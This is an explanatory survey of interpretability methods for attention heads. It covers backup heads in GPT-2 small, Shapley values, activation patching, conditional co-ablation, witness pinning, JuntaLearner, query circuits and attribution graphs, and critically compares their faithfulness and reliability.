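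Mueller expects single ablations to find the primary head in preemption cases and miss only the backup. This holds only to the extent that the backup fails to replace the primary's contribution. Here the primary's measured effect is a tenth of what it contributed, and it would be zero if the backup replaced it fully. Researchers usually keep only the heads whose effect exceeds some threshold, and a threshold of 0.5 would exclude both heads.

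Mueller also recommends the reverse test, switching components on where they are normally inactive. Starting with both heads off, this gives 2.0 for the primary and 1.8 for the backup. An experimenter would now notice both heads, but the results hardly distinguish the head that produced the answer from the one that would have produced it if the primary had been off.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. It takes each order in which the players could join, records how much each one adds on joining, and averages. Two heads have only two orders:

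$$\begin{aligned}
\phi_P &= \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(2.0 - 0) + (2.0 - 1.8)\big] = 1.1 \\
\phi_B &= \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1.8 - 0) + (2.0 - 2.0)\big] = 0.9
\end{aligned}$$

*Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applies Shapley values to whole models, using the on/off switches that Michel and colleagues introduced and taking the model's score on validation data as the payoff. The exact calculation requires evaluating every combination of heads. For GPT-2 small that is $2^{144}$, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$ evaluations, so researchers instead remove heads in randomly sampled orders. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) describes two further shortcuts. The first is to stop going through an order once fewer than half of the heads are left. The second is to stop sampling a head once the sign of its value is reasonably certain, which separates helpful heads from harmful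 ones but can leave the size of the value uncertain.

Shapley values can divide credit unfairly even though they add up to the total (here, 2.0). The backup gets 0.9, almost half the credit, even though the primary head worked as usual and the backup added nothing to the answer.

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, give an example where SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, clearly assigns responsibility wrongly. A bank rejects all women outright and checks credit scores only for men. Alice has bad credit and the bank turns her down. SHAP splits the responsibility about evenly between her gender and her credit score, although the bank never looked at her score.

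The same thing happens with the heads in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers causes a drop of 0.28 logits, removing the eight backups causes a drop of 0.30, and removing all eleven causes a drop of 1.30. If we treat each group as one player, the Shapley values are 0.64 for the name movers and 0.66 for the backups. Yet in the intact model, the name movers directly contribute 2.52 logits and the backups 0.57. The Shapley calculation gives the backups slightly more than half of the credit, mostly for what they would do if the name movers were removed.

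### The interaction inside a patching score

Activation patching can corrupt a head in a good run or restore it in a bad one, and with backups the two results can be far apart. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that they differ by exactly one term:

$$\text{effect of corrupting} = \text{effect of restoring} + \text{interaction}$$

The interaction is the part of the head's effect that depends on what the rest of the model is processing. For the primary head in the example, it is $0.2 - 2.0 = -1.8$.

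Name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small looks much like that primary. Over 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, restoring it raised the logit difference by 2.58 on average, more than any other head. Corrupting it lowered the difference by only 0.29, which ranked twelfth among the heads. The interaction was −2.28, so almost nine tenths of the head's effect disappeared when the rest of the model was working normally.

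Ranking heads by the effect of restoring them doesn't solve the problem, because it misses other heads. The duplicate token and previous token heads help detect the repeated name, but the corrupted prompts in this experiment had no repeated name. Restoring one of these heads does almost nothing when the rest of the model is processing a sentence without a repeat.

The interaction also doesn't show which head is the backup. In the two-head example, it is −1.8 for both heads ($0 - 1.8$ for the backup). A negative interaction only suggests that a head overlaps with something else in the model.

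*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* also shows that "backup" is a loose label. Four of the eight backups behave like name movers, but for three of those four, corrupting the head had about the same effect with or without the name movers. One of them, 9.0, can't be a backup in the strict sense because it never receives the name movers' output and so can't respond to their removal. Two of the name movers are in its own layer and the third is in the next one. Other heads do respond. The effect of corrupting 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were gone, and 11.2 went from hurting the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

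The effect of a whole group of heads can also change sign. Corrupting all the heads outside the 26-head IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already corrupted. So whether those other heads help with the task depends on the state of the circuit.

### Finding backups by removing the primary

If a backup only matters once the primary is gone, the obvious way to find it is to remove the primary and test the other heads again. Gong and colleagues turn this into a method named conditional co-ablation. They choose a primary set $S$ and remove every other head $u$ twice, once from the intact model and once from the model without $S$. A head's score is the growth in its effect:

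$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u \mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

Here $\delta_u$ lists the change in every token's logit after removing $u$ from the intact model, and $\delta_{u \mid S}$ does the same for the model without $S$. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of such a change. It is the variance of the changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability $p_t$ in the intact model and averaging over prompts:

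$$\mathcal{E}(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_t p_t\, (\delta_t - \bar{\delta})^2, \qquad \bar{\delta} = \sum_t p_t\, \delta_t$$

Subtracting the mean $\bar{\delta}$ removes any change that raises all logits equally. The method can be used without knowing which answer is correct. If "Mary" and "John" were the only tokens and the model gave "Mary" 97%, the backup's score in the two-head example would rise from 0 to $0.97 \times 0.03 \times 1.8^2$, or about 0.09, while an idle head's score would stay at 0.

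Gong and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, measurements on the intact model can't do this job. Their proof uses a small made-up model whose logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[\,q + (1-q)\,b\,\big]\, w$$

The primary head sets $q$ to 1, and removing it sets $q$ to 0. The backup's activation is $b = 1$, and $w$ is a fixed change to the logits. A third, irrelevant head also has an activation of 1 but doesn't appear in the formula. While $q = 1$, the formula multiplies the backup by zero, so removing the backup changes nothing and the slope of the output with respect to $b$ is zero. The irrelevant head has the same activation, slope and removal effect, so any score computed from those three quantities must be equal for the two heads. Once $q = 0$, removing the backup loses $w$, while removing the irrelevant head still changes nothing.

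On GPT-2 small, conditional co-ablation recovered the known backups with an AUC of 0.941. This is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5. The best intact-model attribution score tested, a refined form of attribution patching, reached 0.665. Measuring heads only after removing the name movers reached 0.758, so most of the gain came from comparing heads before and after the removal. The ranking was weaker at the top, where only four of the first eight heads were known backups. Some of the apparent mistakes may be due to labeling errors, since heads like 9.0 are labeled as backups but don't act as backups in this sense.

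The proof covers only scores that measure each head separately, and it assumes a completely dormant backup, whereas real backups contribute 0.57 logits. Gong and colleagues found that two simple measurements on the intact model also recover the backups. Measuring whether the size of a head's output rises and falls with the name movers' outputs reached 0.93. Measuring how much a head attends to the correct name reached 0.96, but this works only if you already know what name movers do.

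The main drawback is that researchers have to supply the primary set. Giving the method just one of the three name movers still worked (AUC 0.94), but adding four unrelated heads to the right set lowered the AUC to 0.74. With wrong sets of three heads that did similar damage, it fell to about 0.40. A strong backup masks the primary head's effect in single ablations, so researchers first need another way to find the primary head, such as measuring its direct effect on the logits.

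It's also unclear how much of an advantage conditional co-ablation has outside GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues tested it on eight other models, none of which has documented backups, using sequences of random tokens that the model has to repeat. They removed the main heads for this task plus ten others. Averaged over model families, this did 6.7 times as much damage when conditional co-ablation picked the ten as when they were picked at random. But the refined attribution patching score, which uses only the intact model, did just as well, at 6.9 times.

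### Pinning a witness

Conditional co-ablation finds backups, but it doesn't measure how much credit the primary deserves. For that, we can go back to Suzy and Billy. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) belongs to a line of work that repairs the counterfactual test by holding some facts fixed. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome depends on it once we hold some other facts as they actually were. (A further condition rules out causes with unnecessary parts.)

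In the preemption story, Billy's rock never hits the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw fails the same test, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws. As Urbaniak and colleagues explain, the definition also gets Alice's case right. If we hold fixed that Alice didn't fail a credit check, changing her gender would have got her the loan.

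Facts held fixed in this way are called witnesses, and the description of the case must include them. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) shows that a model that includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke cannot distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's.

For attention heads, pinning a witness means making a later head repeat its output from the ordinary run so that it can't compensate. With $M$ for the patched heads and $W$ for the pinned ones, the effect on prompt $x$ with partner $x'$ is

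$$E(M, x \mid W) = LD(x) - LD\big(x;\; M \leftarrow M(x'),\; W \leftarrow W(x)\big)$$

This is the ordinary total effect when there are no witnesses, and the direct effect when every later component is a witness. Researchers were already using both measurements, and choosing only some of the later components as witnesses gives intermediate ones.

The hard part is choosing $W$. The philosophical definition asks whether any suitable set of witnesses exists, and there are far too many to check. Name mover 9.9 alone has 24 heads in later layers, which can form almost 17 million sets. Urbaniak and colleagues replace the search with an average over randomly chosen sets. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, apply the idea to language models and call the result a witness-integrated set effect:

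$$\text{WISE}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{M,\,W}\big[E(M, x \mid W)\big]$$

In the two-head example, suppose we patch one head at a time and pin the backup in half of the primary's runs. The primary scores $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2 + 2.0) = 1.1$, the same as its Shapley value, but the backup scores 0, while its Shapley value is 0.9. The primary's score depends on an arbitrary choice of how often to pin the backup, and pinning it in nine runs out of ten would give 1.82, so the order of the heads is more informative than their scores.

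In GPT-2 small, adding witnesses reversed the ranking of the primary and backup name movers. Without witnesses, patching the backups had an effect of 0.74 and patching the primaries had an effect of 0.14. With witnesses, the effects were 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the primaries. The ranking with witnesses matches the heads' direct contributions in the intact model, where the primaries supply much more of the answer.

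Averaging over witnesses can also hide the effect it is meant to reveal, as Urbaniak and colleagues warn. Suppose a primary head contributes 2.0 logits and has eight backups, any of which could replace it completely. If we pin each backup with probability one half, only one run in 256 pins all eight. The other runs show no effect, so the average effect is about 0.008 logits.

### JuntaLearner

Sampling enough sets to score every head is slow in a large model, so *Slaying the Hydra* also introduces JuntaLearner, a method that learns which sets are worth testing. It gives each head an adjustable number that controls how likely the head is to be drawn. At each step, it draws several sets of heads, patches each set with values from partner prompts and measures how far the logit difference falls. It then uses gradients to make the more damaging sets more likely to be drawn. In the two-head example,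 removing either head alone lowers the logit difference by no more than 0.2, but removing any set that contains both would lower it noticeably more.

The sets shrink as training proceeds, from 142 heads to 7 in the standard settings for Llama-3.1-8B. The large sets help identify heads that matter only in combination, and the smaller ones help distinguish between the heads in a good set. The final ranking is based on the gradients recorded during training.

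The researchers tested JuntaLearner on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The five tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, repeating a sequence of words and tracking which object is in which box. Each ranking received three scores. Faithfulness is how much of the behaviour remains after patching everything except the top-ranked heads. Kill is how much of it disappears after patching only those heads, relative to patching every head. Net is the kill score minus the average damage to the model's other tasks, so it measures specificity. All three scores give extra weight to small circuits, and the table shows averages over the 15 combinations of model and task.

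| Ranking | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, settings chosen for each task and score | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one group of settings per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

With one group of settings per model, JuntaLearner did about as well as patching heads one at a time, a method that backups ought to make unreliable. It did better with tuned settings, especially on net, but the researchers chose those settings because they scored highest on the measures in the table, so the advantage is probably overstated. The clearer gain is speed on large models. On the slowest task for Llama, training took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower.

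The standard settings for all three models pin no witnesses. Pinning every eligible head lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3 it improved net but lowered kill and faithfulness. In its standard settings, JuntaLearner therefore doesn't use the technique that returned the name movers to the top of the ranking, and it handles interactions only by patching heads in sets.

Witnesses can still be useful. The kill score lets all the unpatched heads respond as usual, so a ranking does better on it by putting a primary head and its backups together near the top. Pinning measures what the primary head contributed while everything else worked normally, which none of the three scores tests.

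A more basic objection is that pinning can put the model in a state that never occurs naturally. The primary's output comes from another prompt, while the backup's output stays what it was before the change. On ordinary text the backup would have responded, so later components may receive a combination that never occurred in training, and some of the measured effect could be spoofing. The rock story is odd in the same way. With Suzy gone, we have to imagine that Billy throws perfectly at an intact bottle and the rock somehow doesn't hit it.

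The formula for a witnessed effect works on a single pair of prompts, but the published scores are averages. JuntaLearner trains on 100 to 200 pairs per task and produces one ranking for all of them, and conditional co-ablation averages over 96 prompts. A head that is the primary on most prompts may have contributed little on a particular one, where a so-called backup supplied the name instead, and neither ranking would show this.

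## Tracing one answer through heads and other components

A ranking of heads, even for a single prompt, doesn't show how they work together. In the IOI example, the name movers attend to "Mary" partly because the S-inhibition heads, which depend on a signal from earlier heads, steer them away from "John". A fuller explanation of one answer would be a circuit for that prompt, made up of the heads, MLP blocks and connections between them that account for the output.

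### Query circuits

Wu and Barez's *Query Circuits* treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP blocks. Each connection carries one node's output to a later node. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has 386,713. Given a prompt $q$, the aim is to find a fixed number $N$ of connections that reproduce the model's behaviour on $q$ while all the others carry values from a paired prompt $q'$.

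As in activation patching, the paired prompt determines what the circuit can explain. For multiple-choice questions, Wu and Barez keep the options but replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?". This replacement picks out connections that relate the question to the options. If they had changed the option labels from letters to numbers, they would mostly have found connections used to match labels.

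Researchers usually score a circuit with the same kind of faithfulness ratio as before, labelled NFS in the table below. A score of 0 now corresponds to the model's performance on $q'$ instead of an empty circuit's performance, so the denominator is the model's performance on $q$ minus its performance on $q'$. On a single prompt, that difference can be tiny or negative. The table shows three marketing questions from MMLU, where performance is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the wrong ones.

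| Connections in circuit | Model on $q$ | Model on $q'$ | Circuit on $q$ | NFS | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 250,000 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

In the first row, the model's performance differs by only 0.12 between the two prompts, so a circuit that overshoots by 0.14 appears to recover more than twice the model's performance. In the second row, the model does better without the question than with it, so a circuit that does worse than the model does on either prompt gets a score above 1.

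The last column is Wu and Barez's replacement, normalized deviation faithfulness. With $L$ for performance, $M$ for the full model and $C$ for the circuit, the formula is

$$\text{NDF}(C) = 1 - \min\left( \left| \frac{L(M(q)) - L(C(q))}{L(M(q)) - L(M(q'))} \right|,\ 1 \right)$$

This score is 1 when the circuit matches the model exactly and 0 when the circuit misses by at least as much as the paired prompt does. Overshooting now lowers the score as much as undershooting, and one odd prompt can't dominate an average. But the error is still measured relative to the gap between the original and paired prompts, which can be small. An error of 0.14 gives a score of 0 on the first question and about 0.67 on the third.

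### What averaging contributes

A circuit made for one prompt ought to explain that prompt better than a circuit made for a whole dataset. Wu and Barez found the opposite when they chose connections with EAP-IG. On IOI, with a budget of 1,000 connections, single-prompt circuits recovered less than 50% of GPT-2 small's performance on average, while the dataset-level circuit recovered about 65%. (These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second is for performance over the whole dataset, where overshooting on one prompt can offset undershooting on another.)

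They blame this partly on the same gradient noise that kept extra EAP-IG steps from helping. On any one prompt, a connection that carries no relevant information can get a high score and take up part of the budget. Suppose a useful connection scores 1 on every prompt, while 10,000 useless ones have scores scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. On one prompt, about 230 of the useless connections will outrank the useful one. If the noise is independent between prompts, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard deviation to 0.05, and practically none will outrank it.

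Averaging also shrinks the score of any connection that matters only for this answer, just as it shrinks noise. That may be why averaging the scores over a question and nine paraphrases worked no better than using the question alone. Averaging also doesn't help with connections that matter only in combination, because the method still scores them one at a time.

The results were worse on exam questions. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 connections, or 25.9% of the total, to beat a random selection on MMLU's astronomy questions. Either these answers depend on a large part of the model, or the method was choosing the wrong connections.

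### The best of ten circuits

To find out which, Wu and Barez used a search they call Best-of-N sampling:

1. Have another language model write nine paraphrases of the question.
2. Score every connection separately on the original and on each paraphrase.
3. Build a circuit of the same size from each of the ten sets of scores.
4. Run all ten circuits on the original question and keep the one with the highest NDF.

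The winning circuits had an average NDF of 0.6 on MMLU questions with only 5,000 connections (1.3% of the model). Wu and Barez describe this as recovering about 60% of the model's behaviour. Circuits built using scores from the original question alone needed about 200,000 connections to do as well, so the standard method was missing much smaller circuits that worked.

Choosing a circuit by the same score that is then reported inflates that score. Luck alone doesn't explain the result, since the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits were ten times as large. But a circuit for one prompt has to match only one number, and trying more candidates makes a match more likely. Even adding random noise to the original scores, without any paraphrases, produced some small circuits that scored well. A reader who doubts a particular circuit could test it on a paraphrase that wasn't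 used in the search.

Wu and Barez also tested the reverse, corrupting the circuit's connections and keeping all the others. Performance fell to about the level of a random circuit. The same happened with circuits from the weaker methods, which hadn't reproduced the answer, so this test can't show which circuit explains the answer better.

The overlap between circuits is more encouraging. One comparison, for a single IOI prompt, covered seven circuits of 500 connections each: one from the whole dataset, one from the prompt itself and five from its "paraphrases" (other IOI prompts). All seven shared 66 connections, whereas random selections would share none. Another 23 were in every circuit except the prompt's own, as we'd expect if noise on that prompt had kept them out.

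### Tracing back from the output

Query circuits need a paired prompt. An earlier method, from Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, doesn't. It starts from the final vector at the last token and works backwards. Each vector in the residual stream is a sum, $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, and the method gives each term a share of the credit:

$$\text{importance}(z_j) = \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}, \qquad p_j = \max\big( \|y\|_1 - \|y - z_j\|_1,\ 0 \big)$$

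Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The method keeps the terms above a threshold, then repeats the calculation for the vectors they came from, until it reaches the prompt. This takes one forward pass. On IOI it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for a method that patches connections one by one.

The formula measures how closely a term resembles the sum, not how much the term affects the answer. Suppose two heads contribute $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$, for a total of $(4, 2)$. The formula gives each head half of the credit. But if the choice between "Mary" and "John" depends only on the first entry, the first head contributed three times as much to that choice as the second. A term that points in the opposite direction from the sum gets no credit, however large it is.

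On IOI, the routes consisted largely of heads that Wang and colleagues had already found, plus several others that were almost always present. Those extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names. *The Same But Different* (2024) also notes that the method tends to find more generic components and larger circuits than path patching. Ferrando and Voita consider this an advantage because generic heads also help produce the answer. That's reasonable, but explaining why the model chose "Mary" over "John" still requires a comparison. The method also finds routes without intervening on the model, so checking a route requires ablating its heads on that prompt and seeing whether the answer changes.

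Information flow routes take the attention weights as given. Franco and colleagues try to explain them, also using only one forward pass. They start from the components with a direct effect on the answer. For each head they reach, they look for earlier outputs whose removal would push the head's attention weight below a threshold, then trace those outputs back in the same way. For an IOI prompt in GPT-2 small, this gives an average of 85 components and 154 connections. Because the threshold applies only to attention weights, finding out whether the traced signals affect the model's answer would still require deleting them and looking at the logits. Franco and colleagues did this for some of the signals and often found an effect on IOI performance.

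### Attribution graphs

Whole heads and MLP blocks do many different jobs, so even a correct circuit of them can be hard to interpret. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic therefore build circuits from smaller units. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a replacement model by training a network with millions of features to replace the MLP blocks, leaving the attention heads unchanged. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning. The largest replacement for an 18-layer language model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions.

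For a single prompt, they remove the remaining mismatch by adding an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP block's output, and by fixing the attention weights and normalisation at their values from the original run. The output then matches exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. These changes are useful because they make each feature's input a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. An attribution graph shows these contributions, pruned to the ones that most affect the output.

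The graph has to be tested on the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, but by the same reasoning it should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12.

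The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention, but errors compounded over later layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for individual steps than for a long chain from prompt to answer.

### How heads enter the graph

In these graphs, heads carry information along the connections between nodes and aren't nodes themselves. The graphs don't show why the heads attended where they did, which is sometimes all that needs explaining. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it.

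Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap in two steps. First, they divide each connection among the heads that carry it. For a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$, head $h$ carries

$$f_s f_t \, \big( v_t^{\top} W_O^h W_V^h v_s \big)\, a_{ij}^h$$

where $f$ is how active a feature is, $v$ is its direction in the residual stream and $a_{ij}^h$ is the attention weight. Then they explain the attention. Before softmax, a head's score for two positions depends on the product of their vectors. Writing each vector as a sum of features turns the score into a sum over pairs of features, one from each position.

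In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads seemed to attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally", but only in their effect on where these heads attend. The model then predicted other common names for aunts.

They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the heads to get this result. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that other heads were compensating, as backup heads do in GPT-2 small. A graph of the ordinary run wouldn't show this compensation.

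The method also explains attention to only one position at a time. Softmax makes each position's attention weight depend on the scores of all positions, so a head may attend to "Sally" mainly because the other positions scored low. Their scores are available, but someone has to look through them by hand.

### Checking what a head is for

Researchers usually name the heads in a circuit diagram, for example "answer selection head", based on what they do on a few prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for checking these names against ordinary text. The tool shows where a head attends across a large dataset and which features account for its attention and output.

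Researchers found the answer selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku through multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts where it was most active contained one. It seems to pick out earlier text that the model is about to repeat. Another head, previously known for measuring the width of a line of text, also links the two parts of years (such as "1" and "776") and the pieces of long words.

Researchers can use HeadVis to choose experiments on a single text, though it doesn't measure a head's effect on an answer. In a passage about Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had added Zambia-related features. The attention weight was 0.87. Luger and colleagues suspected that the later head links things that don't belong together, so they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the weight dropped to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries,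 the median weight was 0.27. This supports their guess, but most mismatched countries produced a much lower weight than Ivory Coast.

### Is it the circuit the model used?

Several subsets of heads can each be enough for a task, so a circuit that reproduces an answer may not be the one the model uses to produce it. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 small for IOI circuits while penalising any reuse of connections. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that had only 96 in common. Both gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one on every prompt.

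Chen and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that several mechanisms coexist in the model's normal operation, because it sets every connection outside the circuit to zero, which never happens in normal use. Deleting the first circuit leaves 93% of the second one's connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, slightly worse than guessing. Either the 96 shared connections are vital, or the second circuit works only when most of the model is switched off.

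Circuits that look different may also be noisy versions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying from an earlier sequence, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits differed, even between repeated runs with equally common tokens, but connections found at one level of token frequency generally helped at the others too. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

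They also found that accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing connection from the chosen components instead of only the chosen connections. A list of heads can therefore seem to explain an answer because of connections that the search didn't select.

However, we can't assume that different circuits are always equivalent. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and got circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

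Yavuz found that non-overlapping groups of neurons can each change the same answer, though this seems to depend on the model's confidence. It held in 13 of 15 cases where the original margin was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 where the margin was higher. This pattern is plausible because a smaller margin takes less to overturn, but it is only suggestive, since Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results.

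*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a two-node example to show what a better test would look like. Both nodes, $A$ and $B$, copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only $A$, only $B$, or both reproduces the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$.

Intervening on the nodes shows which circuit matches the model. If the input is 1 and an experimenter sets $A$ to 0, the full model still outputs 1 because of $B$, but the circuit with only $A$ outputs 0. Setting $B$ to 0 rules out the circuit with only $B$ in the same way, so only the circuit with both nodes always agrees with the model.

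Backup heads complicate this test. Suppose $B$ is a backup that stays at 0 until $A$ fails. The circuit with only $A$ correctly describes how the model reached its answer, but it fails the test. Pinning $B$ as a witness, at the value it had in the original run, distinguishes this case from one where $B$ was already supplying the answer alongside $A$. When $A$ is set to 0, the model then outputs 0 if $B$ is a backup and 1 if $B$ was already active.
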